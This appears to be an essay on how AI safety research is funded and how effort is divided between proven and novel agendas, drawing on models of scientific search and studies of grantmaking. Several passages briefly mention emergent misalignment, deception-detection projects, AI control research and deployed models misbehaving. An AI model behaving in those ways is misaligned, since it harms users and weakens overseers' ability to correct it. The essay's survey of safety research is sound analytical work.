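Training programmes give some idea of where the next researchers will work. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) collects the projects and mentors that four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) list publicly, and labels each with research themes. Garg, who had been applying for such positions, treats each project as a senior researcher's bet on what a newcomer should learn.

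Lists like these are more current than papers, and they include work that may never produce one. But they only show what mentors offered, and a mentor may give a newcomer a small, safe project while pursuing something much stranger alone. Labels also overlap, so adding them up counts some projects more than once. SPAR (2026) listed 137 projects for the spring, including one on spotting signs of deception in a model's internal activity that is labeled "alignment", "AI control" and "mechanistic interpretability".

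### Who pays

*A genealogy of AI safety* has the most detailed record of funding. It lists 79 grants up to 2025, worth about $764 million in total, which fund policy work and training programmes as well as alignment research.

Coefficient Giving made 23% of these grants by value, the UK's AI Security Institute 21%, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund, 19%. ARIA, a British government research agency, made another 10%. But the list omits many of Coefficient Giving's grants. Coefficient Giving's annual totals for AI safety up to 2024 add up to about $305 million, compared with $177 million in the list, and using the larger figure raises its share to about a third. The government figures also include promised money, such as Canada's five-year budget of $36.5 million.

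Nearly all the money came from philanthropy until about 2023, and the field now depends less on one donor than it did then. That could change quickly, because in 2026 Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million, nearly as much as all its earlier grants in the list combined.

The split by topic is less reliable than the split by funder. The list shows $96.7 million for evaluations, nearly all of it from 2024 and 2025, and only about $1 million for interpretability. The writer concludes that interpretability gets about 37 times more scientific attention than expected from its funding. But grants don't include the salaries that Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay their own interpretability researchers, or the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire. A funder who took the figure as evidence of a shortage could end up adding money to one of the field's busiest areas.

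### Whether alignment is crowded

*Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024, provides a rough check on whether researchers with different views do similar work. Seven of them expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model, while four expected something quite different. Yet the experts were most excited about interpretability, evaluations and governance research. Interpretability and evaluations now account for half of the papers and posts in Arb Research's review.

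That fits the idea that people follow one another, but there is another explanation. Two of the seven thought researchers should concentrate on language models regardless of how likely these models were to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can yet study the alternatives. The sample was also small and included nobody from MIRI, whose staff were invited but unavailable, so it probably understates how much opinions differ.

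The aims of interpretability research have recently become more uniform. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding how neural networks work, but over the past year has moved toward research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier.

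Lindsey's reasons are practical. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Models have also misbehaved in real use, and researchers need to find out why. Two teams with the same needs can reach the same answer independently. But if both put less into the long-term goal, an additional researcher may now contribute more to it than before, if it is achievable at all.

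Staff numbers alone don't show where more people would do the most good. Five more people would increase the number working on iterative alignment by 1% and the number working on neglected approaches by a third. But if the fifteen people already working on neglected approaches have tried the best ideas and found nothing, the five might still do more good by improving RLHF. Dividing people equally among agendas would make sense only if every agenda were equally promising and had the same room for more people.

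### New groups and new agendas

*A genealogy of AI safety* records 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year, and seven in 2025. Its search covered recent years more thoroughly than early ones, so part of the peak may come from better records. Many of the new organisations had one to five people and worked on interpretability, security or monitoring models' written reasoning, so the field may have gained many groups but few new agendas.

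Alignment researchers have taken up new topics. Control did not appear in the three companies' papers up to July 2024, but the field produced 22 papers and posts on it in the year to November 2025. Another 17 were about emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. Arb Research calls emergent misalignment a new agenda. New organisations have also brought less familiar ideas. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, wants to build a "Scientist AI" that models the world without pursuing goals of its own.

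The field seems able to take up new questions quickly when existing models can help answer them, but it is less clear that it makes room for research that starts from different assumptions. Research on control and emergent misalignment grew quickly through experiments on language models, whereas Arb Research found only two papers or posts on Scientist AI.

Some funders have noticed the pull toward familiar topics. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor to a research organisation known for unusual projects worried that the organisation might be turning to mainstream interpretability. The donor accepted that this might bring in more money, but thought the field needed a home for "weird ideas".

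### Proven and novel work

None of these counts sorts projects by whether their methods are proven. Arb Research labels agendas by general approach and by whether they aim at average or worst cases, but these labels do little to separate proven methods from new ones. For example, it describes neglected approaches, a deliberate search for overlooked ideas, as engineering for the average case. It describes *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) the same way, though that agenda covers filters and monitors around a finished model, including defences that companies already use.

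The staff estimates give a very rough share for proven methods, if we count all iterative alignment as proven work and nothing else. The 500 people doing iterative alignment make up about 45% of a combined field of 1,100 if none of them are among the 600 in the growth analysis, and 83% of the field if all of them are. The lower figure is more plausible because the growth analysis mostly left out product teams, so the overlap is probably small. But some people on those teams are surely trying new methods, and some of the other 600 are refining old ones.

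Counts of alignment research can also miss work on successful methods. *A genealogy of AI safety* found 25 preprints on RLHF and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Most machine-learning researchers now treat these methods as ordinary tools, so a paper that improves them may never mention alignment. The newest ideas are often missing too, because nobody has written them up. The work that is counted can be hard to classify. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) files RLHF under teaching values to models, next to much less tested methods. It was written by a postdoctoral researcher who admits to knowing some areas better than others.

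A useful count would have to start with individual projects. Researchers could randomly sample projects from fellowships, companies and grant lists, and record whether each project's main method had already worked on a current model when the project began. Two people could label a few hundred projects separately and check how often they agreed.

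## What models of search say about the right split

Even an exact count of researchers would not show how much one more would add to either kind of work. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of how to divide effort between proven methods and new directions. These models leave out most of what happens in real research, but they help show which facts the right split depends on.

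### The value of trying an uncertain option

Bandit problems, such as the commuter's choice between two roads, are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler wants to play the best machine but has to try worse ones to find out which it is.

Suppose a research group has a method that reliably fixes five faults a year. A new method has a one in three chance of fixing nine a year and otherwise fixes none, and a year's trial will show which. On average the new method fixes three a year, fewer than the existing method's five. At the end of each year there is a 10% chance that the work has to stop, so the work lasts ten years on average.

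If the group keeps the old method, it can expect to fix 50 faults. If it tries the new one, there is a one in three chance that the method works and fixes 90 on average. Otherwise the group loses a year and goes back to the old method, which leaves it with 45. Weighted by these odds, the expected total from trying the new method is 60, so the group should try the method that looks worse. It gains because it can keep the new method if it works and drop it if it doesn't. A trial has no extra value if the group would carry on as before whatever the result, or if, like the commuter in her last week, it has no time left to use what it learns.

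The Gittins index, which the statistician John Gittins developed in the 1970s, turns this reasoning into a score for each option. If the group also had a third method with a guaranteed result, the uncertain method's index would be the guarantee at which the group was equally willing to take the guarantee now or try the uncertain method first. Here the index is 7.5 faults a year, well above the average of three. Each year the group should use the method with the highest index, and recalculate as results come in.

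Following the index gives the best expected total only if the group uses one method at a time, results from one method reveal nothing about the others, unused methods stay the same, and the chance of having to stop is constant. Alignment research meets none of these conditions. Researchers pursue many directions at once, a discovery in interpretability can change the prospects of scalable oversight, and each generation of models changes what people can try. The index still shows that the case for trying a direction can be stronger than its average prospects suggest.

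### Total payoff or the best final choice

The group in this example wants the largest total, so every fault it fails to fix during a trial counts against the trial. Other searchers care only about ending up with the best option.

Suppose a new drug has cured seven of ten patients and an old one five of ten. A doctor who wants to cure as many of the next patients as possible will give most of them the new drug. A health service that will treat millions of people after the trial would rather keep testing both drugs on similar numbers of patients, because choosing the worse drug would do far more harm than a few extra failures in the trial.

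Alignment is mostly like the health service's problem. People most need an adequate method by the time AI systems become capable of causing a catastrophe, and an idea that fails before then mainly takes up researchers' time. This favours more exploration than a company would choose if it only wanted its next few models to behave well. The comparison isn't exact, because current models can already do harm and better-behaved ones may help with later research. It is also better to aim for a high chance that at least one direction has produced a working method by the deadline than to aim only to identify the best direction, which somebody would still have to develop.

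### Ten teams and two directions

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines a group of chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. On the available evidence, one of two methods gives each chemist a better chance, so they all sensibly choose it. But only the other method can find the structure, so the problem remains unsolved. Kitcher's real example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical arguments seemed to show that no force could move continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it.

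Suppose ten teams choose between two directions. If n teams work on A and m teams work on B, the chances of success are:

A: 0.6 × (1 − e^(−0.5n))

B: 0.2 × (1 − e^(−0.5m))

However many teams join, A's chance of success can't exceed 60% and B's can't exceed 20%. Each extra team adds less than the one before. A has a 24% chance with one team, 58.2% with seven, and 59.6% with all ten. The last three teams therefore add only 1.4 percentage points to A's chance, whereas working on B they would give it a 15.5% chance.

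How much that helps depends on whether A and B tend to succeed in the same circumstances. The table gives the chance that at least one succeeds.

| Teams on A and B | A and B independent | B works only where A fails | B works only where A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| 8 and 2 | 64.1% | 71.5% | 58.9% |
| 7 and 3 | 64.7% | 73.7% | 58.2% |
| 6 and 4 | 64.4% | 74.3% | 57.0% |
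| 5 and 5 | 63.3% | 73.4% | 55.1% |

If the directions are independent, moving three teams to B raises the chance of success by about 5 percentage points. If B works only where A fails, the same move raises it by 14 percentage points. If B works only where A does, B is no backup for A, and each team that moves to B slightly lowers the chance of success.

The value of a second direction therefore depends on how often it would work when the first one fails, which can matter more than its overall chance of success. For example, direction C might be half as promising as B, with at most a 10% chance of working, but work only where A fails. Seven teams on A and three on C would have a 66.0% chance of success, slightly better than the 64.7% from adding an independent B.

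The possible gain from spreading is also larger than the possible loss. Suppose a funder doesn't know whether B is independent of A or works only where A does. Moving three teams gains 5.1 points if B is independent and loses 1.4 if it isn't, so the move is worth making if the funder thinks the chance of independence is at least 22%.

Nobody has measured such correlations in alignment, but people can reason about them. RLHF fails when raters can't tell which answer is better, and researchers designed debate for that situation, so debate might work where RLHF doesn't. Two designs of sparse autoencoder would probably fail together if a network's activity doesn't divide neatly into meaningful parts. Krakovna advises looking for reasonable assumptions that no other agenda covers, which is an informal way to search for directions like C.

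### When a few teams are not enough

The formulas above assume that the first team on a direction adds the most. Kitcher also considered a curve on which a few people achieve little, but progress speeds up once enough have joined and then levels off.

On this curve, the best split depends on how many teams a direction needs to reach its full potential. Suppose again that B works only where A fails, which favours spreading most. If three teams are enough for either direction, putting seven on A and three on B gives an 80% chance of success, compared with 60% for putting all ten on A. If a direction needs all ten teams, the same split gives only a 51% chance, so all ten should work on A.

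Some alignment directions seem to need few people at first. A few researchers with a simulated robot could show that RLHF was promising. MIRI's attempt to replace machine learning may have needed many more engineers than it had, though Soares could not say whether a shortage of effort was the problem. For most agendas, nobody knows how progress changes as more people join.

### How competition for credit can spread researchers

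Kitcher argued that ambition could help spread scientists across directions, even though no central planner assigns them. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and every team on the successful direction has an equal chance of winning it. Teams will leave a crowded direction when another offers them a better chance of the prize.

With the original formulas, and B working only where A fails, each of ten teams on A has a 6.0% chance of winning the prize. The first team to move to B has a 7.9% chance, so it moves. A second team would have a 6.3% chance on B but already has 6.6% on A, so it stays. The field settles at nine teams on A and one on B, with a 67.2% chance of success, compared with 74.3% under the best split. If the teams ignored the prize and each chose the more promising direction, all ten would work on A and the chance of success would be 59.6%.

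Michael Strevens, another philosopher, developed a related argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if someone else was a week behind. Strevens explains this custom as a way to allocate researchers among research programmes for society's benefit. It works especially well when a second success would add little, because society then loses little by not rewarding it.

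These arguments assume that teams know roughly what each direction's chances are and how many others are working on it. Kitcher defends this as an idealised version of the ordinary judgement that a method is getting too much attention. The prize also fails to draw teams to a new direction if a lone team can achieve little there. Suppose a direction needs three teams to reach its full potential. A team that moved alone from A to B would have a 5.2% chance of the prize, less than the 6.0% it has on A, so nobody moves. If two moved together, each would have a 7.4% chance. Kitcher therefore saw an advantage in laboratories whose directors can move several people at once. Resolution's division directors can hire whole groups, so it might be able to start a direction that no individual would join alone.

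The hardest condition for alignment to meet is that people must be able to recognise a correct answer. Chemists can check a proposed structure, but alignment researchers win credit for results on current models, so competition may encourage the streetlighting that Wentworth describes. The custom of rewarding only the first success also suits alignment badly, because a second method that fails in different situations could still be a valuable safeguard.

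### Mavericks, followers and two programming errors

Kitcher's model suits a race to a single answer, but often one useful finding leads to others and the search continues. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates that kind of research as scientists exploring a landscape.

The landscape is a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square represents one approach to a topic, with its own question, methods and background theory. Neighbouring squares represent similar approaches. A square's height represents the importance of what a scientist would discover there. Most of the landscape is flat and worthless, but there are two hills. The scientists start on the flat part and can see only nearby squares.

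Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. "Controls" ignore everyone else, wander until they find a slope, and climb it. "Followers" prefer neighbouring squares that others have visited and found valuable. "Mavericks" prefer squares that nobody has visited. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, after 80 steps on average. Ten controls found both in 95% of runs, but took about 6,000 steps. Ten followers never found both. When Weisberg and Muldoon added ten mavericks to 400 followers, the share of valuable squares the group explored rose from 17% to 28%. They thought this was partly because mavericks led followers to better places. They concluded that the ideal community would have many followers and a few mavericks, assuming that mavericks cost more to support.

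*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) traces much of this to mistakes in the program's code. On flat ground, controls stood still 98% of the time. Followers were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was better than their own, but the code also let them move to one that was equally good. A lone follower on flat ground would therefore take one step and then go back and forth between the same two squares forever.

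With the errors corrected, ten controls found both peaks in every run, after 107 steps on average. Ten mavericks found both in 75% of runs and ten followers in 79%, and both groups took slightly longer than the controls. Alexander and colleagues also counted the discoveries of mavericks and followers separately. A hundred followers explored 23% of the valuable squares when they worked alone and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mavericks added their own discoveries but did not make the followers more productive.

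Alexander and colleagues then tried scientists who all follow the same rule of steering away from anyone who comes too close. A hundred of them typically found both peaks in 37 steps, compared with 54 for a hundred mavericks. A field can therefore have varied projects without varied kinds of people. In alignment, researchers with ordinary attitudes to risk could cover many directions if each avoided duplicating the others' work.

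Alexander and colleagues' deeper objection was that similar approaches have similar value on the original landscape, so a discovery in one place is a good clue to what lies nearby. They built other landscapes in which a scientist holds up to 96 beliefs, and the value of each may depend on several of the others. When similar sets of beliefs had similar value, copying other people's successful changes could cut the time needed to reach a good position to about a quarter. When their values were unrelated, copying made almost no difference to how well the scientists did. Using a related model, Pöyhönen (2016) found in *Value of cognitive diversity in science* that diversity and learning from others helped only when problems were difficult enough.

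Nobody knows which search landscape alignment resembles. If small changes to RLHF keep producing better methods, it makes sense to work close to what has already succeeded. But if an adequate method needs several unfamiliar ideas at once, each useless without the others, the success of existing methods is a poor guide to where to look.

### Explorers and the people who build on their work

Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, kept the two hills but changed how the scientists search. The original followers spent much of their time repeating work, which added nothing in the simulation. Real scientists can also read about research less similar to their own than the followers could. Thoma replaced the followers with "extractors", who look for an unexplored approach close to someone else's best discovery. "Explorers" go as far as they can from what others have done.

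The result depends on how far scientists can see and move. When they could reach only the next square, all-explorer groups usually did best. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15% of the landscape's total value, while an even mix of explorers and extractors had found 8%. Once scientists could see and move three squares or more, mixed groups did best, because explorers found the hills and extractors noticed and came to work on them. Mixing also made success more reliable. At a range of ten squares, the results of extractor-only groups after 150 rounds varied about four times as much as those of groups with 40% explorers.

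When scientists could move anywhere, mixed groups still did best but progressed more slowly than when their range of movement was limited to ten. Thoma thinks they were slower because the extractors all rushed to the higher hill and neglected the lower one.

The history of RLHF roughly fits Thoma's account. Many machine-learning researchers could refine the original idea because they could read the first papers and already had most of the necessary skills. An advance in agent foundations might not attract the same help, because fewer people could understand it or switch to working on it. If so, a funder who pays for explorers may also need to pay someone to explain their work and train others to use it.

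In Thoma's simulation, each extractor also discovered more than four times as much value as each explorer at a range of ten squares, even though the group needed both. A funder who compared individual results would keep the extractors and drop the explorers. Thoma suggests that prestige and special grants may persuade enough people to explore, but the simulation fixes the number of explorers, so it doesn't test this.

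### Can less communication help?

Even a good direction can lose all its researchers after a run of bad luck. Zollman (2007) studied when this happens, using a bandit model that two economists developed.

In one model of search, doctors choose between an old drug that cures 50% of patients and a new one that cures either 50.1% or 49.9%, but they don't know which. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better, then updates that opinion using the results of everyone they are in touch with. If the new drug is better but an unlucky set of results persuades every doctor to abandon it, nobody collects more evidence about it, so they never discover their mistake.

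This is more likely when all the doctors see all the results, because the same unlucky results can discourage everyone at once. If each hears from only two others, some will keep using the new drug, and their later results may persuade the others to return to it. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections were more likely to settle on the better drug, but took longer. March's simulation of an organisation that learns from slow conformers has a similar explanation.

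Stubbornness can have the same effect as isolation. Zollman warned in a later paper, which *transient diversity* quotes, that the two together were worse than either alone, because people then keep disagreeing for too long.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with many other settings, running each at least 10,000 times. Fewer connections helped only when the two options were very close, the group was small and each person collected little evidence at a time. Otherwise, they slowed learning and brought no benefit, so the simulations don't show that scientists should generally share less.

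When the gap between the options is small, a doctor's results can easily mislead both the doctor and everyone who hears from that doctor. If the new drug cures 50.1% of patients, a doctor who treats 1,000 people will see it cure fewer than half of them about 46% of the time. If it cures 55%, that will happen less than once in a thousand times.

Some parts of alignment may fall within the narrow range where isolation helps, because many agendas have few people and a year's results may barely show whether a direction would work on a much more capable AI. But Zollman's doctors have a further advantage over alignment researchers, because their results are accurate on average and they will eventually learn the truth if they treat enough patients. If a proxy task is misleading, more results will make alignment researchers more confident in the wrong answer, whether or not they share those results.

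Keeping results private also has disadvantages that the model leaves out, as with MIRI's unpublished project. Rosenstock and colleagues argue that there are other ways to help a group with a difficult problem that don't have the drawbacks of reduced communication. Alignment researchers could publish everything but have a few people agree to pursue a promising direction until it has been fairly tested, even if early results are poor. Goodfire's continued work on interpretability after Google DeepMind changed course may have this effect without anyone having planned it, since the field will keep getting evidence about the more ambitious approach.

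### What decides the split

The models differ on mavericks and communication largely because they rest on different assumptions about the problem. Kitcher's race to one answer should be more useful to someone who believes, as Wentworth does, that alignment has a single bottleneck. Someone who expects many partial improvements, as Shah does, should find the landscape more realistic.

In Kitcher's model, some inputs affect the best split much more than others. If A and B are independent and B's greatest possible chance is 5% instead of 20%, the best split of ten teams changes only from seven on A and three on B to eight and two. But if B keeps its 20% and extra teams remain useful for longer, so that 0.1 replaces 0.5 in both formulas, all ten teams should work on A. Whether a novel idea has a 5% or a 20% chance may therefore matter less than how long extra teams remain useful, at least when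 the leading direction is already crowded.

People know the goal of alignment reasonably well and roughly how many researchers work on some agendas. They can compare the assumptions behind different directions to make an informed guess about which would fail together. Nobody has good estimates of each direction's chance of success, of whether similar methods will have similar value, or of how quickly extra researchers stop helping.

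The last of these is probably the easiest to learn about, because a funder can ask independent reviewers how much the latest teams on an agenda have added compared with the first teams.

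## Whether funders can choose and support risky research

A funder who wants to back unusual research usually asks reviewers which proposals are good. If reviewers mark down unfamiliar ideas, conventional projects will win even the money meant for novel ones. The funder also has to offer terms that let grantees take risks.

### How reviewers score novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 short proposals to score from 1 to 10. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or what other reviewers thought of it.

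To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers calculated what share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in a published paper. After they adjusted for topic, the author's record and features such as length, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. Most of this gap came from the most novel fifth. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. *Evaluating Novelty* (2017), on panels that choose research and development projects, similarly argues that organisations prefer an intermediate level of novelty.

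The 2.67-point estimate deserves some caution because it depends heavily on adjustments. The researchers could assign reviewers at random but could not assign novelty, and without adjustments the gap was only 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. The adjustments may be right, since novel proposals might happen to be on topics that reviewers like, which would hide a penalty for novelty. Boudreau and colleagues also could not rule out that the most novel proposals really were worse.

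The researchers have firmer evidence that a reviewer's expertise affects the score. Reviewers who worked closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than those who worked furthest from it. Because assignment was random, this closeness probably caused the difference, which the researchers attribute to experts noticing more faults. If only the closest reviewers' scores had counted, proposals would have moved more than 30 places in the ranking on average.

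A new alignment agenda may have no close experts, which should raise its score, but its novelty should lower the score. A funder can reduce the first effect by choosing reviewers whose expertise is about equally close to the proposals they read. The penalty for novelty is harder to remove, because it did not depend on how close the reviewer was, and averaging more opinions does not help if all the reviewers share the bias.

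### A funder that asked for risk

The European Research Council (ERC) opened in 2007 with the stated aim of funding "high risk/high gain" research. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) studied a sample of about 10,000 applications from its first seven years, when slightly more than 10% of applicants succeeded. They could not read the proposals, so they judged each applicant's risk-taking by their earlier papers. They checked whether the applicant had published at least one highly novel paper in the previous five years, meaning one in the top 1% of its field for new pairs of cited journals.

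These applicants succeeded about as often as everyone else, but they were also more likely to have a highly cited paper, which greatly improved anyone's chances. When the researchers compared applicants with similar records, those with novel papers were less likely to succeed. The table converts the results into chances of success for an applicant who would have a 10% chance with neither a novel nor a highly cited paper.

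| | No highly novel paper | At least one highly novel paper |
|---|---|---|
| No highly cited paper | 10% | 7% |
| At least one highly cited paper | 20% | 15% |

The penalty was larger for people early in their careers and smaller when the researchers used a looser definition of novelty. The journal version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), adds that the penalty was larger for applicants at less prestigious institutions.

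ERC panels could choose freely, and the council reminded them of its mission. One panel member nevertheless advised applicants not to be fooled by the slogan and not to "forget the feasibility aspects". The panels also usually tried to reach consensus, which may work against risky proposals because people disagree about them more. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 7, 7 and 7, and another 10, 10 and 1. Both average 7, but a panel that wants everyone to be comfortable will choose the first. A funder could let one enthusiastic reviewer rescue a proposal, which is a reasonable idea but has not been tested much.

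Veugelers and colleagues list similar results from other countries. A Swiss programme meant for breakthrough research attracted more applications from scientists with a record of novel research, but was less likely to fund them. In France, such scientists were more likely to apply to programmes for new areas but no more likely to win funding. A study of more than 18,000 Australian proposals found that those combining more distant fields were less likely to be funded.

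None of these studies shows that the reviewers were wrong. Novel papers are more likely to become hits, but nobody knows how many novel projects produce no paper. A panel that wants most of its projects to produce something may be right to avoid novel ones, but a funder who cares mainly about rare successes should worry when panels do this. In *Funding Risky Research*, Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers point out that applicants and funding agencies, not just reviewers, may avoid risk. Telling a panel to be bold will not help much if scientists have already left their strangest ideas out of their applications.

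### The Howard Hughes study

The best-known evidence that funding terms matter comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared life scientists funded under two sets of terms. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets scientists change direction. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had shorter review cycles and deliverables set in advance, and were hard to renew if the project failed.

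HHMI chooses outstanding people, so comparing them with average NIH grantees would be unfair. The researchers instead compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They used each scientist's record to estimate the chance of an HHMI appointment, and gave more weight to prize winners who closely resembled the people HHMI chose. Then they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

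HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, defined as papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier paper. Changes in their topics also suggest they were exploring new lines of research.

The number of flops rose by about as much as the total number of papers, so the extra flops, which people often cite as a sign that HHMI scientists took more risks, may simply reflect higher output. If the comparison group published 100 papers, with 5 hits and 10 flops, the HHMI group would have published 139, with about 10 hits and 13 or 14 flops. The share of hits would rise from 5% to 7%, while the share of flops would stay at about 10%. On these figures, HHMI's terms produced many more great papers without making bad ones much more common, though the figures also leave out projects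 that led to no paper.

The study can't show which of HHMI's terms made the difference. HHMI also provides generous funding and prestige, either of which could help a scientist do better work. Its selectors may also have noticed promise that didn't show up in the scientists' publication records, in which case some of the gain would have happened without the appointment.

### Tolerating early failure and rewarding late success

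Gustavo Manso, one of the three researchers, published a theory in the same year that explains why such terms should work. Someone who tries a new idea will probably fail at first, but will learn whether to continue. Paying people for quick results or dismissing them for early failure therefore discourages them from trying new ideas.

Suppose a researcher has a two-year grant. A familiar method produces a result in 60% of years. A new idea has a 30% chance of working, and if it works, it produces a result in both years. If it fails, the researcher loses the first year and returns to the familiar method in the second. The table shows the average number of rewards the researcher would receive under three sets of terms.

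| Terms | Familiar method | New idea |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for a result in either year | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| The same, but the grant ends if the first year fails | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| A reward only for a result in the second year | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Only the last set of terms makes the new idea worth trying. Under those terms, the funder ignores failure in the first year and rewards the researcher for whatever the failure taught. Tolerating failure would not be enough by itself, because paying researchers the same whatever happened would give them no reason to work. Rewarding late success partly solves the problem, described earlier, that funders often can't tell bad luck from idleness.

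The theory may also help explain why the ERC had less effect than HHMI. ERC grants last five years and average about 2 million euros, which should give scientists room to take risks. But Veugelers and colleagues found no sign that winning one made a scientist more likely to produce a highly cited paper. Established winners did not produce more novel work either. Among early-career scientists, winners did more highly novel work than unsuccessful finalists, partly because those finalists cut back on it. The researchers suspect that the finalists had learned that novelty is not rewarded.

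One possible reason for the difference is that ERC winners had to compete for their next grant before panels that seemed to penalise novelty, whereas HHMI decided whether to renew its own scientists and could renew them despite a slow start. But the two studies used different measures and comparison groups, and five years may be too short for the ERC's effects to appear. Still, a long grant may not change what people do if they expect the next funder to be cautious.

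### Managers, lotteries, prizes and fast grants

Some funders try to avoid panels. The US Defense Department's research agency, founded as ARPA in 1958, hires programme managers for a few years at a time. They choose projects, set milestones and stop work that isn't going well. The rationale is that one informed person can back an idea a committee would reject, and can move money as results come in. Supporters point to successes such as the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, but these examples don't show how many projects failed.

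Officials given discretion do not always take more risks. The US National Science Foundation once let its programme officers fund risky proposals without outside review. According to a study that Veugelers and colleagues summarise, the officers used only a small part of the money available, even though several of the projects they funded had transformative results. An official who will be blamed for a visible failure may be as cautious as a review panel.

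Krakovna's suggested lottery among proposals that pass a first filter is known as a partial lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some of its grants this way since 2013. The argument for a lottery is that reviewers can't reliably rank good proposals. In Boudreau's experiment, differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores. There is little evidence about whether lotteries lead to better research, but lotteries make this easier to test, because a funder can fairly compare winners with losers.

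A lottery also can't fund proposals that reviewers have already rejected, so it helps novel work only if the initial review is lenient. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are highly novel, and reviewers pass half of the ordinary ones but only a quarter of the novel ones. The lottery then includes 40 ordinary proposals and 5 novel ones, so novel proposals receive on average 11% of the grants despite making up 20% of the applications.

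Prizes let a funder pay for results without judging proposals, which works best when everyone can recognise success. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Alice chose and left in Wentworth's example. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but nobody solved the problem. Such a contest can attract people the funder would never have thought to ask. But with a prize for a finished result, the researcher bears all the risk of failure, the opposite of HHMI's approach. Someone who needs three years' salary to try an idea can't rely on a small chance of winning a prize.

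Small, fast grants are useful when an idea needs a quick test. Fast Grants, a private programme set up in 2020 during the pandemic, aimed to answer scientists within 48 hours. In a later survey, 64% of the recipients who replied said that their work would not have happened without the grant. This is some evidence that the grants worked, but the recipients had reason to be grateful and there was no comparison group. A stronger argument for small grants is that a cheap trial can reveal problems with an idea before a funder spends much more on it. Such grants could have covered the early RLHF experiments, but probably couldn't cover the development of a new theory of agents.

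### What alignment funders look for

Coefficient Giving has tried both open calls and a more active search. In 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it issued a *Request for Proposals* covering adversarial machine learning, sophisticated misbehaviour in language models, transparency, "trust from first principles" and alternative approaches. The funder wanted safety techniques for AI agents close to human ability, as well as techniques that might still work on superintelligence. The first goal suits methods that researchers can test on current models, while the second leaves room for more speculative work.

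Open calls did not bring Coefficient Giving everything it wanted. Peter Favaloro, one of its grantmakers, said that staff shortages had limited its technical funding, but that when the team looked for projects it was missing, it was surprised to find few excellent ones ready to start. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written from inside the organisation, describes a move toward working out what the field lacks and then finding people to provide it. This takes much more staff time per dollar, and Coefficient Giving closed an open call to make room for it. Its *Project Tailwind* (2026) is a search of this kind for founders who will take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

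An active search gives grantmakers some of the freedom of ARPA's managers. They don't have to wait for a good proposal, and they can support someone who doesn't yet have a record in the field. But a search usually fills gaps that the funder can already see. An open call lets strangers propose projects that nobody at the funder had thought of, so a funder that wants both kinds of project has reason to keep some form of open call.

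The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project used an open call to attract independent ideas and people from outside the field. In November 2025 Geoffrey Irving, then at the institute, reported that his team had reviewed more than 800 applications from 42 countries and found about 100 very promising, with a funding shortfall of £13–17 million (Irving 2025). The range of applications suggests that the call reached the people it was meant to, but doesn't show whether the project chose the best proposals. Because it had more strong applications than it could fund, the project was also in a good position to try a lottery. Drawing at random among proposals that reviewers already like loses little, even if the reviewers can rank them slightly better than chance.

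ARIA, the British agency behind Safeguarded AI, follows the ARPA model. The programme originally aimed to build an AI "gatekeeper" that would use mathematical models and proofs to check that other AI systems were safe. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the £59 million programme now aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical systems, and it has an open funding track for cybersecurity. Much of the mathematics is the same, but the new aim is closer to protecting computers and infrastructure than to aligning a very capable AI. Programme managers are supposed to change course like this, but doing so can turn a bet on a distant problem into work on a nearer one, much as interpretability teams have moved toward practical tasks.

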